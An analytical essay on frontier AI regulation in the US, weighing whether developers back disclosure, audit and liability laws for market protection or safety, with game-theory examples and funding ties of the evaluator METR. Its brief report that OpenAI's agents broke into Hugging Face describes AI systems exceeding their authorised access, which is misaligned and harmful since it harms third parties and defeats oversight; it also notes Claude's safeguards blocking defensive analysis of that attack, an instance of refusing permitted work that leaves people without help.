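# Why frontier AI developers support liability and disclosure rules: market protection or safety

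## Liability rules, disclosure rules and the firms that ask for them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Recent American laws usually define them as companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only a handful do in 2026. Several of these companies have asked legislators to regulate them, and have backed laws that make them publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents and, in Illinois, open their safety practices to outside auditors. Observers disagree about their motives. Critics say such rules burden smaller rivals more than the leading firms, and so protect the firms that ask for them. The firms say the technology is dangerous enough to need rules. A third view is that they support mild rules now to head off severe ones later.

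The firms also disagree with one another, above all about who should pay when a model causes harm. In April 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have limited developers' liability for mass disasters. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), a developer would owe nothing for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, if it had a public safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protection also covered cases in which a model helped someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while keeping the technology available.

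In July the governor of Illinois signed a different bill, SB 315, which requires safety plans, incident reports and yearly audits. This time Anthropic and OpenAI were on the same side. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports Anthropic's support, and Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports OpenAI's.

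Disclosure rules have much wider support than liability rules, and a company's record on one is a poor guide to its position on the other. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told a conference in September 2026 that disclosure, transparency and outside auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). He did not name liability as a point of agreement. But some industry groups have resisted disclosure and auditing too. Large business and technology groups opposed California's disclosure bill in 2025, and TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the Illinois audits.

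### What each kind of rule requires of a developer

A disclosure rule is a legal duty to publish safety plans and test results or to report incidents. The state laws require three kinds of document. The first is a standing plan, which the statutes call a frontier AI framework. It describes which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, what result would count as too dangerous, what the developer would then do, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. With each new model, the developer must also publish a shorter report on intended uses, restrictions and risks. When something goes badly wrong, it must report the incident to a government agency within a fixed time.

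These duties cover catastrophes, not everyday harms such as a wrong medical answer or a defamatory sentence. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, gives a typical definition. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

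A rule that requires only disclosure lets a company decide most of what goes into its plan. A developer that publishes a modest plan and follows it has mostly complied with the law. The FRONTIER Act would narrow this freedom by letting a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for the plans.

An audit duty obliges a developer to let an outsider check whether it followed its own plan, whether that plan is good enough, or both. The first check relies mostly on records, while the second requires judgment about risks nobody has measured well. Illinois requires yearly compliance audits. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would require the same of large developers. The very largest would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether their precautions are adequate, which the bill defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic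 risk. TechNet objected that the Illinois bill would make private actors reach "highly subjective determinations", an objection that applies more strongly to an adequacy test than to a check of records.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm that one's product or conduct has caused. An injured person sues and proves the case, and a court orders the developer to pay. That prospect gives the developer a reason to take care beforehand, but the company chooses its own precautions, without required filings or inspections. Disclosure rules impose a separate duty, and a developer that files every document on time can still lose a lawsuit over harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that broke a disclosure rule would owe the government up to $1 million per violation per day, even if nobody had been harmed.

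### Negligence, strict liability and the shield

AI developers can already be held liable under tort law, the ordinary law of civil wrongs, though how courts will apply it to general-purpose models remains largely open. A liability bill therefore either adds to the liability developers already face or reduces it.

Existing law mainly uses two liability standards, negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, the injured person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A well-known formula from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand treats a precaution as reasonable when B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to show a lack of care. Courts apply this standard to abnormally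 dangerous activities such as blasting, and in a modified form to defective products.

Negligence and strict liability differ in who bears the losses from accidents that care does not prevent. Suppose a safety test costs $10 million and lowers the chance that a model causes a $1 billion loss from 3% to 1%. The test reduces expected harm by $20 million, twice its cost, so a developer that skips it is negligent. If a developer runs the test and the loss still occurs, it owes nothing under negligence and the victims bear the loss, whereas under strict liability it owes the full $1 billion. Both standards give the developer a reason to run the test, provided that courts can establish the facts and the company can pay.

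SB 3444 used recklessness, a far more lenient standard than either. Recklessness roughly means consciously disregarding a serious risk. A developer that skipped the $10 million test out of carelessness would be negligent but not reckless, and under the bill it would have owed nothing for a catastrophe. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that fault typically does not matter when a highly dangerous activity causes harm. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the safety-plan condition very weak for "near total protection". Weil has worked with legislators on bills that would put more liability on developers, so he is a participant in the dispute as well as an expert, but his reading follows from the bill's terms as reported.

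A provision of this type, called a liability shield, protects a developer from suits if the developer meets stated conditions, such as publishing safety reports. A company that endorses a safety-reporting bill with a shield is therefore asking for legal protection as well as reporting rules. Other bills create new grounds for suing. SB 3261, the Illinois bill that Anthropic preferred in April, would have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two bills in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

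### Preemption

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. It matters because states have passed laws on frontier AI and Congress has not. The industry's broadest attempt at preemption failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The FRONTIER Act is narrower. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. It would preserve laws of general application, which normally include negligence law. The bill therefore appears to remove the states' disclosure and audit rules but still allow lawsuits over harm.

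A federal standard of this sort is a ceiling, since states may not go above it. On November 19, 2026, Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the bill, published an outline that replaces the ceiling with "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text had not appeared ten days later. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while an earlier draft of the federal bill gave them 15 days, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. The Illinois deadline would survive a 15-day federal floor but not a 15-day ceiling. A state law might also demand faster reports but weaker audits, and someone would then have to decide whether it is stricter than the federal law.

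### The laws and their status in December 2026

Five measures recur in the debate. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives the Illinois timetable and the signing dates of the three state laws.

- California, SB 1047: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and it never became law.
- California, SB 53: Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it is in force.
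- New York, RAISE Act: Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025; it takes effect on January 1, 2027, as WXXI News reported in October 2026.
- Illinois, SB 315: Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026; minor duties start on January 1, 2027, and the safety plans, incident reports and audits on January 1, 2028.
- United States, FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925): Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026; Congress has not passed it.

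The federal bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead with her new version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

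Unlike the other four measures, SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against mass harm and let the state's attorney general sue when a failure led to such harm. The later measures rely on disclosure, with audits added in Illinois and in the federal bill. The veto of SB 1047 is only weak evidence that liability defeated it and that leaving liability out saved the others, because Newsom's veto message criticized the bill's limited focus on the largest models, a feature that SB 53 shares.

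### The parties

Anthropic and OpenAI appear most often in the record. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and both companies make most of their money by selling access to their models. In September 2025, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster.

Google, Meta and Microsoft also train models, but each has a much larger business to protect. Google makes Gemini. Meta makes the Muse models and has released some models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, so it has a particular interest in who is liable for a model once the developer no longer controls it. Microsoft develops its own models, has invested heavily in OpenAI, and sells access to other companies' models through its cloud service. xAI, Elon Musk's company, makes Grok. It sued over a Colorado law on automated decisions in areas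 such as hiring and lending. Colorado rewrote the law before any judge ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Smaller developers include companies that train models below the legal thresholds and companies that build products on someone else's model. Venture capital funds finance many of them and often speak for them in public. Trade associations such as TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association lobby for many firms, so their positions are unreliable evidence of what any one member wants.

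Safety groups, which campaign for rules against severe AI risks, often agree with the large developers on disclosure but disagree with them on preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, considered the FRONTIER Act better than the previous draft but objected to its limits on state law and its lack of a channel for whistleblowers.

### Why motive matters to a lawmaker, and what it leaves open

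Legislators know less about frontier models than the companies do, so they depend on company witnesses to learn which tests exist, what the tests cost and which duties are workable. A witness who stands to gain from a clause may, without lying, select the facts that favor it. Knowing a company's motive also helps a legislator guess which details the company will fight over during drafting, and whether its support will last once the rule starts to hurt its business.

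A rule's merit depends on how much harm it prevents, what it costs and who bears the cost, and those effects are the same whoever lobbied for it. A company could press for incident reporting purely to embarrass a competitor, and the reports might still save lives. Good intentions can also produce a poor rule. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told KQED that he had mixed feelings about SB 1047 because its precise tests would have gone out of date quickly. If he was right, people who sincerely wanted safety drafted part of that bill badly.

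When a rule's effects are unknown, its supporters' motives are still somewhat relevant to judging its merit. Legislators who cannot judge a technical clause directly have reason to trust it less if they learn that its advocate profits from it. That reason weakens as evidence about the clause's costs and results improves.

Public statements rarely show why a company supports a rule. Amodei said of the disclosures in SB 53, "This is something that Anthropic actually already does." A company could truthfully say this either because it believed in the disclosures and wanted its rivals to meet the same standard, or because it wanted an advantage from a law that would change little for itself and more for others. In the same interview, Amodei said that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

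## The case that the rules protect large developers from rivals

The accusation Amodei hoped to avoid, that Anthropic wants to stifle competition, rests on an old argument in economics. In 1971 George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, published *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, which treats regulation as something an industry seeks. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes its best-known claim, that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit.

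Stigler listed four things a government can give an industry: money, control over entry, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. He thought established firms would usually rather have control over entry than money, because a subsidy draws in newcomers who then share it. Voters put up with this because a rule worth millions to each protected firm may cost each consumer only a few dollars a year. The firms therefore hire lobbyists, while the consumers never hear of the rule.

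Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska who opposes most technology-specific legislation, thinks AI is unusually exposed to this process because lawmakers lack technical expertise and even an agency with good engineers has to ask companies how they actually use their systems. The companies can then recommend their own practices as the standard, knowing that competitors with less money or different methods will struggle to meet it. Amodei's remark that Anthropic already made the disclosures in SB 53 is consistent with this account. But the standard would have done little to hamper Anthropic's largest rivals, since OpenAI and Google had also published safety frameworks before the law passed.

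### How a firm gains from a rule that costs it money

Stigler's theory does not explain why a company would ask for a burden it must also carry. Steven Salop and David Scheffman offered an answer in a 1983 article, *Raising Rivals' Costs*. A company can profit immediately from raising its competitors' costs, even if none of them closes. They raise their prices or sell less, and the company either takes some of their customers or raises its own prices. If it instead tried to ruin them by cutting prices, it would lose money at once and might never win it back.

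A large developer gains if the extra profit it earns when the rules weaken its rivals exceeds its own cost of compliance. This condition can be written as m × ΔR > C, where ΔR is the extra revenue, m is the share of that revenue it keeps as profit, and C is the cost of compliance.

Suppose a hypothetical developer with $60 billion in yearly revenue and a 30% profit margin pays $50 million a year to comply with a new rule. It breaks even if the rule brings in about $167 million in extra sales, which is less than 0.3% of its revenue. It could also break even without gaining any customers if weaker competition let it charge about 0.08% more. For a rival with $200 million in revenue, the same $50 million would equal a quarter of its revenue.

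Because the break-even point is so low, a large company's willingness to pay for compliance is poor evidence of good faith. But the example does not show that the extra sales will arrive. If the law exempts the small rival, the large developer gains no sales from it and loses $50 million.

An audit is a fixed compliance cost if its price does not depend on how many customers a company has. A fixed cost does not make the next customer more expensive to serve, so a small rival that pays for the audit has no immediate reason to raise its prices. The large developer gains only if the cost discourages some rivals from starting up, deters their investors, or stops them from training a larger model. These effects take years to appear. Every other large developer would share in the gain, whether or not it had lobbied for the rule, so the theory does not easily explain why one company would lobby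 harder than its peers.

### Altman's license and Sacks's accusations

The suspicion took hold in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new federal agency to license work on models above a certain level of capability. The agency could withdraw a company's license for breaking safety standards. Licensing is the clearest case of the control over entry that Stigler described, and Altman proposed it while his company led the market. He also told the senators that new rules should not hold back small companies or open-source projects.

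*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied that hearing and five others the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, which supports Dickinson's point about where lawmakers get their information.

OpenAI did not stick to the licensing proposal. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". According to Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!*, the company's policy proposal of April 2026 called for regulation "not to entrench incumbents through regulatory capture" but to protect children and national security, among other aims. Any company would deny seeking regulatory capture, so the change of position is more informative than the denial. A company that counted on licensing to hold back rivals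 would probably have kept asking for it, unless it had decided that the agency would slow it down more than its rivals.

Investors in startups also argued that the rules would protect large developers from rivals. In a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists campaigned for moral reasons to close liquor stores on Sundays, and bootleggers profited from the closures. Andreessen compared some AI executives to the bootleggers, saying they would gain from a government-approved cartel closed to startups and open-source developers. On this account, safety campaigners can be sincere and still serve someone else's commercial interest. Andreessen also had a commercial interest, because his fund invests in AI startups.

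In October 2025, David Sacks, another venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that threatened startups, as Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts. In May 2025, he had called job losses and loss of control over AI legitimate worries, but said that people were exaggerating them far beyond the evidence.

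That October, Amodei replied that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. His point about customers addresses only part of the charge, since Anthropic could want many startups to build products on Claude but very few to train competing models.

By August 2026 Sacks was attacking a different kind of rule, which would require approval before a model's release. He said that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were behind a plan for a body like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, to test and approve models. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans line up for driver's licenses, and predicted long delays and "pure regulatory capture". Approval before release fits Stigler's theory much better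 than disclosure does, because a developer can sell its model on the day it publishes a safety report, while an approval queue can keep a model off the market. Anthropic's models would also need approval, so the company would gain only if the delay hurt its rivals more.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, urged developers to slow down together, admit outside evaluators into their offices, and work with the government on both. Altman agreed. Sacks answered the next day in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier, so they could slow down whenever they liked. He accused them of wanting to form a cartel, replace product liability with a regulatory approval process, and have evaluators close to Anthropic police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier".

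Amodei addressed the accusation again on November 30, in a second essay that proposed five principles for legislation, including a government power to block releases. He wrote that the regulation Anthropic had supported "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". A response on Hot Air, a conservative site hostile to Anthropic, alleges that sample legislation from Anthropic's lobbyists defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 computing operations, though only the draft itself could confirm this. That threshold is a tenth of the figure in the California and New York laws and, by the same account, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. It could cover companies well behind the leaders, which would undercut Amodei's reply unless the bill also exempted companies with small revenues.

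### Fixed audits and growing liability

Mark Zuckerberg conceded part of the critics' case in 2018, when Congress was weighing rules for social media. He said that following more rules is something a larger company "inherently just has the resources to go do", and that it might be harder for a smaller company just starting out. The remark, which Reason quotes in full, carries some weight because Zuckerberg was offering to help write such rules at the time, and the admission could only make his offer look worse. It suggests that larger companies can bear the burden more easily, but it doesn't show why his company accepted it.

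Erick Erickson, a conservative commentator, added liability to the comparison in a September 2026 column for Townhall. "Audits are fixed costs a large company absorbs easily and a startup cannot," the column argues, whereas liability "scales with what a product does". It notes that Amodei's September essay asked for audits and transparency but left out product liability. Erickson disclosed that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote nearly all of the column at his request, so the argument should be judged only on its reasoning.

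The argument holds for a law that replaces the cost of lawsuits with a fixed compliance cost. To extend the invented example, suppose that lawsuits cost every developer 0.5% of its revenue. The company with $60 billion in revenue would pay $300 million a year, and the one with $200 million would pay $1 million. If a law replaced those lawsuits with a $50 million annual audit for each company, the large company would save $250 million a year and the small one would pay $49 million more.

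Only a law with a liability shield offers that trade. SB 3444 would have offered a version of it for catastrophes, with a published safety plan instead of an audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would apparently pay for audits and still face negligence suits. Erickson directed his criticism at Anthropic, but it applies more strongly to OpenAI, which backed SB 3444.

### Why critics think open-weight models are the target

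Erickson's column names Meta, with its open models, as the competitor most exposed to federal regulation, and puts Meta's 2025 profit at more than $60 billion. A company that size can easily afford audits, so the argument about open-weight models has to rest on something other than fixed costs.

These models threaten the revenue of developers that charge for each use of a closed model. Once another developer publishes comparable weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, and companies that host it compete until the price falls close to the cost of running it. According to Erickson's column, the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Hot Air claims that Chinese open-weight models can be up to 30 times cheaper than American alternatives. Startups can also build on open models instead of paying Anthropic or OpenAI. ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks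 Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports two of Sacks's examples, Thinking Machines and Cursor, which both further trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on their own data.

A safety rule can hurt open-weight developers by requiring things they cannot do. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, cut off a user or withdraw the model. A developer that has published the weights can do none of this, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A duty to monitor or recall a model would therefore amount to a ban on publishing its weights, and unlimited liability for what strangers do with modified copies could come close to a ban. A duty to publish a safety plan does not have this effect, because Meta can write one for an open model much as it would for a closed one.

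The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* asks whether open models are the "real target" of Amodei's proposals, though it concedes that he did not mention them. A government power to block releases could restrict open models in particular, since an agency might judge a model safe to sell behind a company's own controls but too dangerous to give away. The state laws support this suspicion much less because they mostly require documents and reports. The magazine also points out that open models can be useful for safety. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face analyzed the attack with GLM, a Chinese open model, because Claude's safeguards blocked the work.

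Chinese competition also complicates the theory. Several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, which American disclosure and audit laws barely reach. Those laws would raise costs mainly for American developers, which would help some of the rivals that Anthropic supposedly fears. They could protect Anthropic from Chinese models only if a separate measure kept those models out of the American market.

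In July 2026, Sacks objected to labeling Chinese open models as the product of stolen intellectual property. He thought the label would scare American developers away from them, and he said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". If he was right, Anthropic's stance on Chinese models protects its market, but its reasons for supporting SB 53 could still be different.

### The charge that a joint slowdown is a cartel

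The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids cartels, which are agreements among competitors to limit output or raise prices. A developer may lawfully slow down on its own, but it risks breaking the law if it agrees with a rival that both will slow down. Amodei acknowledged this problem in his September essay, where he asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations and suggested that the government mediate them.

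Erickson argues in The American Conservative that the developers' losses give them a motive to support the rules. The column puts Anthropic's losses at $10 billion to $15 billion from 2021 through 2025, and OpenAI's at about $14 billion for 2026 alone. Training new models is a large part of the expense, and each company keeps spending because the others do. If they all agreed to slow down at once, each could spend less without falling behind, and customers would wait longer for better models. Each company would be tempted to cheat by training in secret, so they would need a way to check on one another. Erickson compares Amodei's evaluators to the published rates that American railroads once lobbied for, which exposed any company that undercut the agreed price.

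This account of how a slowdown could be profitable is coherent, but a developer that sincerely feared the technology would ask for the same things. If the race is dangerous, a company that drops out alone loses its place while the race continues. A fearful developer would therefore want its competitors to slow down too, outsiders to verify that they had, and legal permission to agree on a slowdown.

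Sacks proposed testing whether the companies wanted safety or market protection by asking them to slow down first and argue about laws afterward. If they refused, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". A refusal would not prove that, because a sincere company might also refuse to slow down alone. A real slowdown would be better evidence of sincerity. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. One critic quoted by Hot Air dismissed this as a missed schedule presented as a safety measure.

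Whether an antitrust waiver would help developers form a cartel depends partly on its terms. Permission to share safety test results would be of little use to a cartel, but permission to agree on training budgets, release dates or prices would be very useful. The disclosure and audit laws need no waiver, because each developer complies separately. A legislator could therefore fully accept the cartel objection to coordinated slowing and still vote for SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act.

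### METR's ties to Anthropic's funders

The rules Amodei wants would give outside evaluators considerable power. An evaluator that favored one developer could approve that developer's models and delay its rivals' models. Critics most often name METR, a nonprofit that measures what advanced AI systems can do and reviews companies' safety claims. Sacks called it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Some of the alleged ties are better supported than others.

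The American Conservative says that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, partly funds METR. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. But there is little evidence that Open Philanthropy currently funds METR. In 2022 it gave about $1.5 million to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. METR's website does not name Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving among its supporters, but that list is incomplete and includes pooled funds that pass on other donors' money.

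A related allegation concerns Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. In September 2026 Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help finance foundations that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relayed the claim without verifying it. Using an upper estimate from Forbes, Protos calculated that the shares could be worth more than $7 billion. Moskovitz replied that his foundation holds all of the shares and that they bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, replied that the shares had not gone to his organization. Moskovitz's answer does not resolve the conflict, because a charity that holds Anthropic shares can still give away more when the company prospers. It remains unproven, however, that this money reaches METR.

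METR's own list of supporters confirms a different tie. Sacks was right that people who invested in Anthropic help pay for METR. The list includes funding recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021. (Erickson's column wrongly says Moskovitz led that round, but he only took part.) The list also includes Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who invested in the same round.

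METR answers that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and that it cannot take donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It does accept significant free use of the companies' models. Its stated limits do not cover donations from outside investors such as Tallinn and Schmidt.

The evidence about staff is more diffuse. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced connections among AI companies, evaluators and charities in the effective altruism movement, which has funded much AI safety work. He found people moving freely among all three. Using a test from METR's own conflict policy, he then considered whether a reasonable outsider who knew every connection would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with oil companies and environmental inspectors. His one example of a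 METR official is a board member who also advised Transluce, another evaluator, which is evidence of close ties among evaluators but not of a link between METR and Anthropic.

METR's published reviews are a more direct test of its independence. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February 2026 claim that its models posed very low catastrophic risk by automating research. An evaluator under Anthropic's control would be unlikely to publish that conclusion.

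Anthropic did have the right to veto publication of a later review or redact any part of it, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They report that Anthropic redacted nothing, that they changed none of their conclusions, and that they expect different terms in future. A veto can influence a review even if nobody uses it, because a reviewer who fears one may write more gently. It also gives the company power over the evaluator that a list of donors would not show.

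These ties would protect Anthropic from its rivals only if evaluators treated the companies unequally. Neither Bak-Coleman nor The American Conservative gives an example of METR doing so. The magazine also reports that Anthropic has since hired Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. Accenture did not grow out of the AI safety movement, so hiring it weakens the claim that only people from Anthropic's own circle will inspect the company. The arrangement also creates a more ordinary conflict of interest, because Anthropic is paying its own inspector.

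## The case that the support is a sincere safety position

The companies that support these rules say that competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage when their rivals are less careful. A company might want to spend three more months testing a model but release it early because a rival would otherwise take its customers. That company would have an honest reason to ask for a law requiring every developer to test. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which everyone in a group would gain if they all cooperated, but each member does better by not cooperating.

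Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, made this argument at OpenAI. They wrote that customers, courts and regulators penalize carelessness in most industries. Askell and colleagues expected those pressures to be weaker for AI because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, many of the people it might harm never bought it, and a disaster could cost more than the developer or its insurer could pay. One developer might therefore cut its safety work to move faster, and the others would cut theirs to keep up. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they have not abandoned safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and the market already make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

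### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers each choose to be careful or careless. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for a developer, counting profit and anything else it values.

| | Its rival is careful | Its rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| The developer is careful | 4 | 1 |
| The developer is careless | 5 | 2 |

If its rival is careful, a developer gets a payoff of 4 if it is careful too and 5 if it is careless. If its rival is careless, those payoffs fall to 1 and 2. Carelessness is the dominant strategy because it is better by 1 whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore choose it and get 2 each, although each would have had 4 if both had been careful.

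Suppose a law imposes a penalty of 2 on a careless developer. Carelessness is then worth 3 against a careful rival and 0 against a careless one, while care is still worth 4 and 1. Care is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so both developers get 4 and neither pays the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect. A developer would sincerely support this law and also refuse to be careful alone without it, since that would leave it with 1. The two developers could instead promise each other to be careful, but such promises can break antitrust law. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) advise developers on that danger in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

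The game penalizes carelessness itself, whereas a disclosure law may not penalize a careless developer whose plan is weak. Liability for harm is closer to the game's penalty. The collective-action argument therefore supports liability at least as well as disclosure, except for harms so large that no developer could pay for them. The argument cannot explain why OpenAI supported the liability shield in SB 3444, which would have removed part of the penalty.

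Disclosure might also work by letting developers see whether their rivals are holding back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms always race if that risk is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At risks in between, either pattern can last. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

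SB 53 reduces this secrecy slightly by requiring developers to give the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in models they use internally. But rivals do not see those summaries, so the direct effect on trust between competitors is probably small.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model want restraint only to protect their future profits. A developer's wish for everyone to slow down therefore doesn't prove that it cares about the public, though concern for the public would make restraint easier to sustain.

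There is some evidence that competition has the effect these models assume. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and they responded to their opponent's last move. A simplified game is a weak guide to how company boards behave, and Anthropic's conduct is more relevant. In February 2026 it dropped a promise to pause development if its safety measures did not keep up with its models. In explaining the change, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

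The argument also depends on speed being valuable. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that companies which enter a market later often do better, since they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If that held for AI, a careful developer would lose less by waiting. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why he called a six-week delay "very substantial".

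### Anthropic's argument and the "Race to the Top"

When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic (2025) wrote that without the law, which would let developers keep competing while disclosure remained "mandatory, not optional", they "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". Amodei had made a similar point in a June 2025 article opposing the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Mint's *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei thinks a 10-year AI regulation freeze is* reports that he noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published their testing methods voluntarily, but doubted that this would last as the commercial stakes rose.

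Amodei (2026) also believes that competition can improve safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A careful company publishes its safety techniques so that others can adopt them, and its practices attract employees and customers, which gives rivals a reason to copy it. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice had made them choose Anthropic. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice.

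If he is right, the payoffs in the game change. Suppose a careful developer always gains 1.5 from better recruits and more loyal customers. Care is then worth 5.5 against a careful rival and 2.5 against a careless one, so it is the better choice even without a law. The better the Race to the Top works, the weaker the collective-action case for regulation becomes. Amodei answers that commercial pressure toward carelessness remains "very real" and that AI is now advancing too fast to rely on example alone. In his September essay, as The American Conservative quotes it, he preferred regulation because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

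It therefore matters how much a careful company loses, and Amodei has not been consistent about this. In September 2025 he told KQED that Anthropic had done its safety testing "while being a profitable and fast-growing company", so other large companies could do it too. That suggests companies could afford to comply with the law, but it undercuts the claim that being careful without a law is ruinous. His description of Anthropic as "profitable" is also doubtful, because its IPO prospectus, filed in October 2026, reports a net loss in every year since 2021, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Safety was not necessarily the cause of these losses, since computing costs alone exceeded revenue in 2025.

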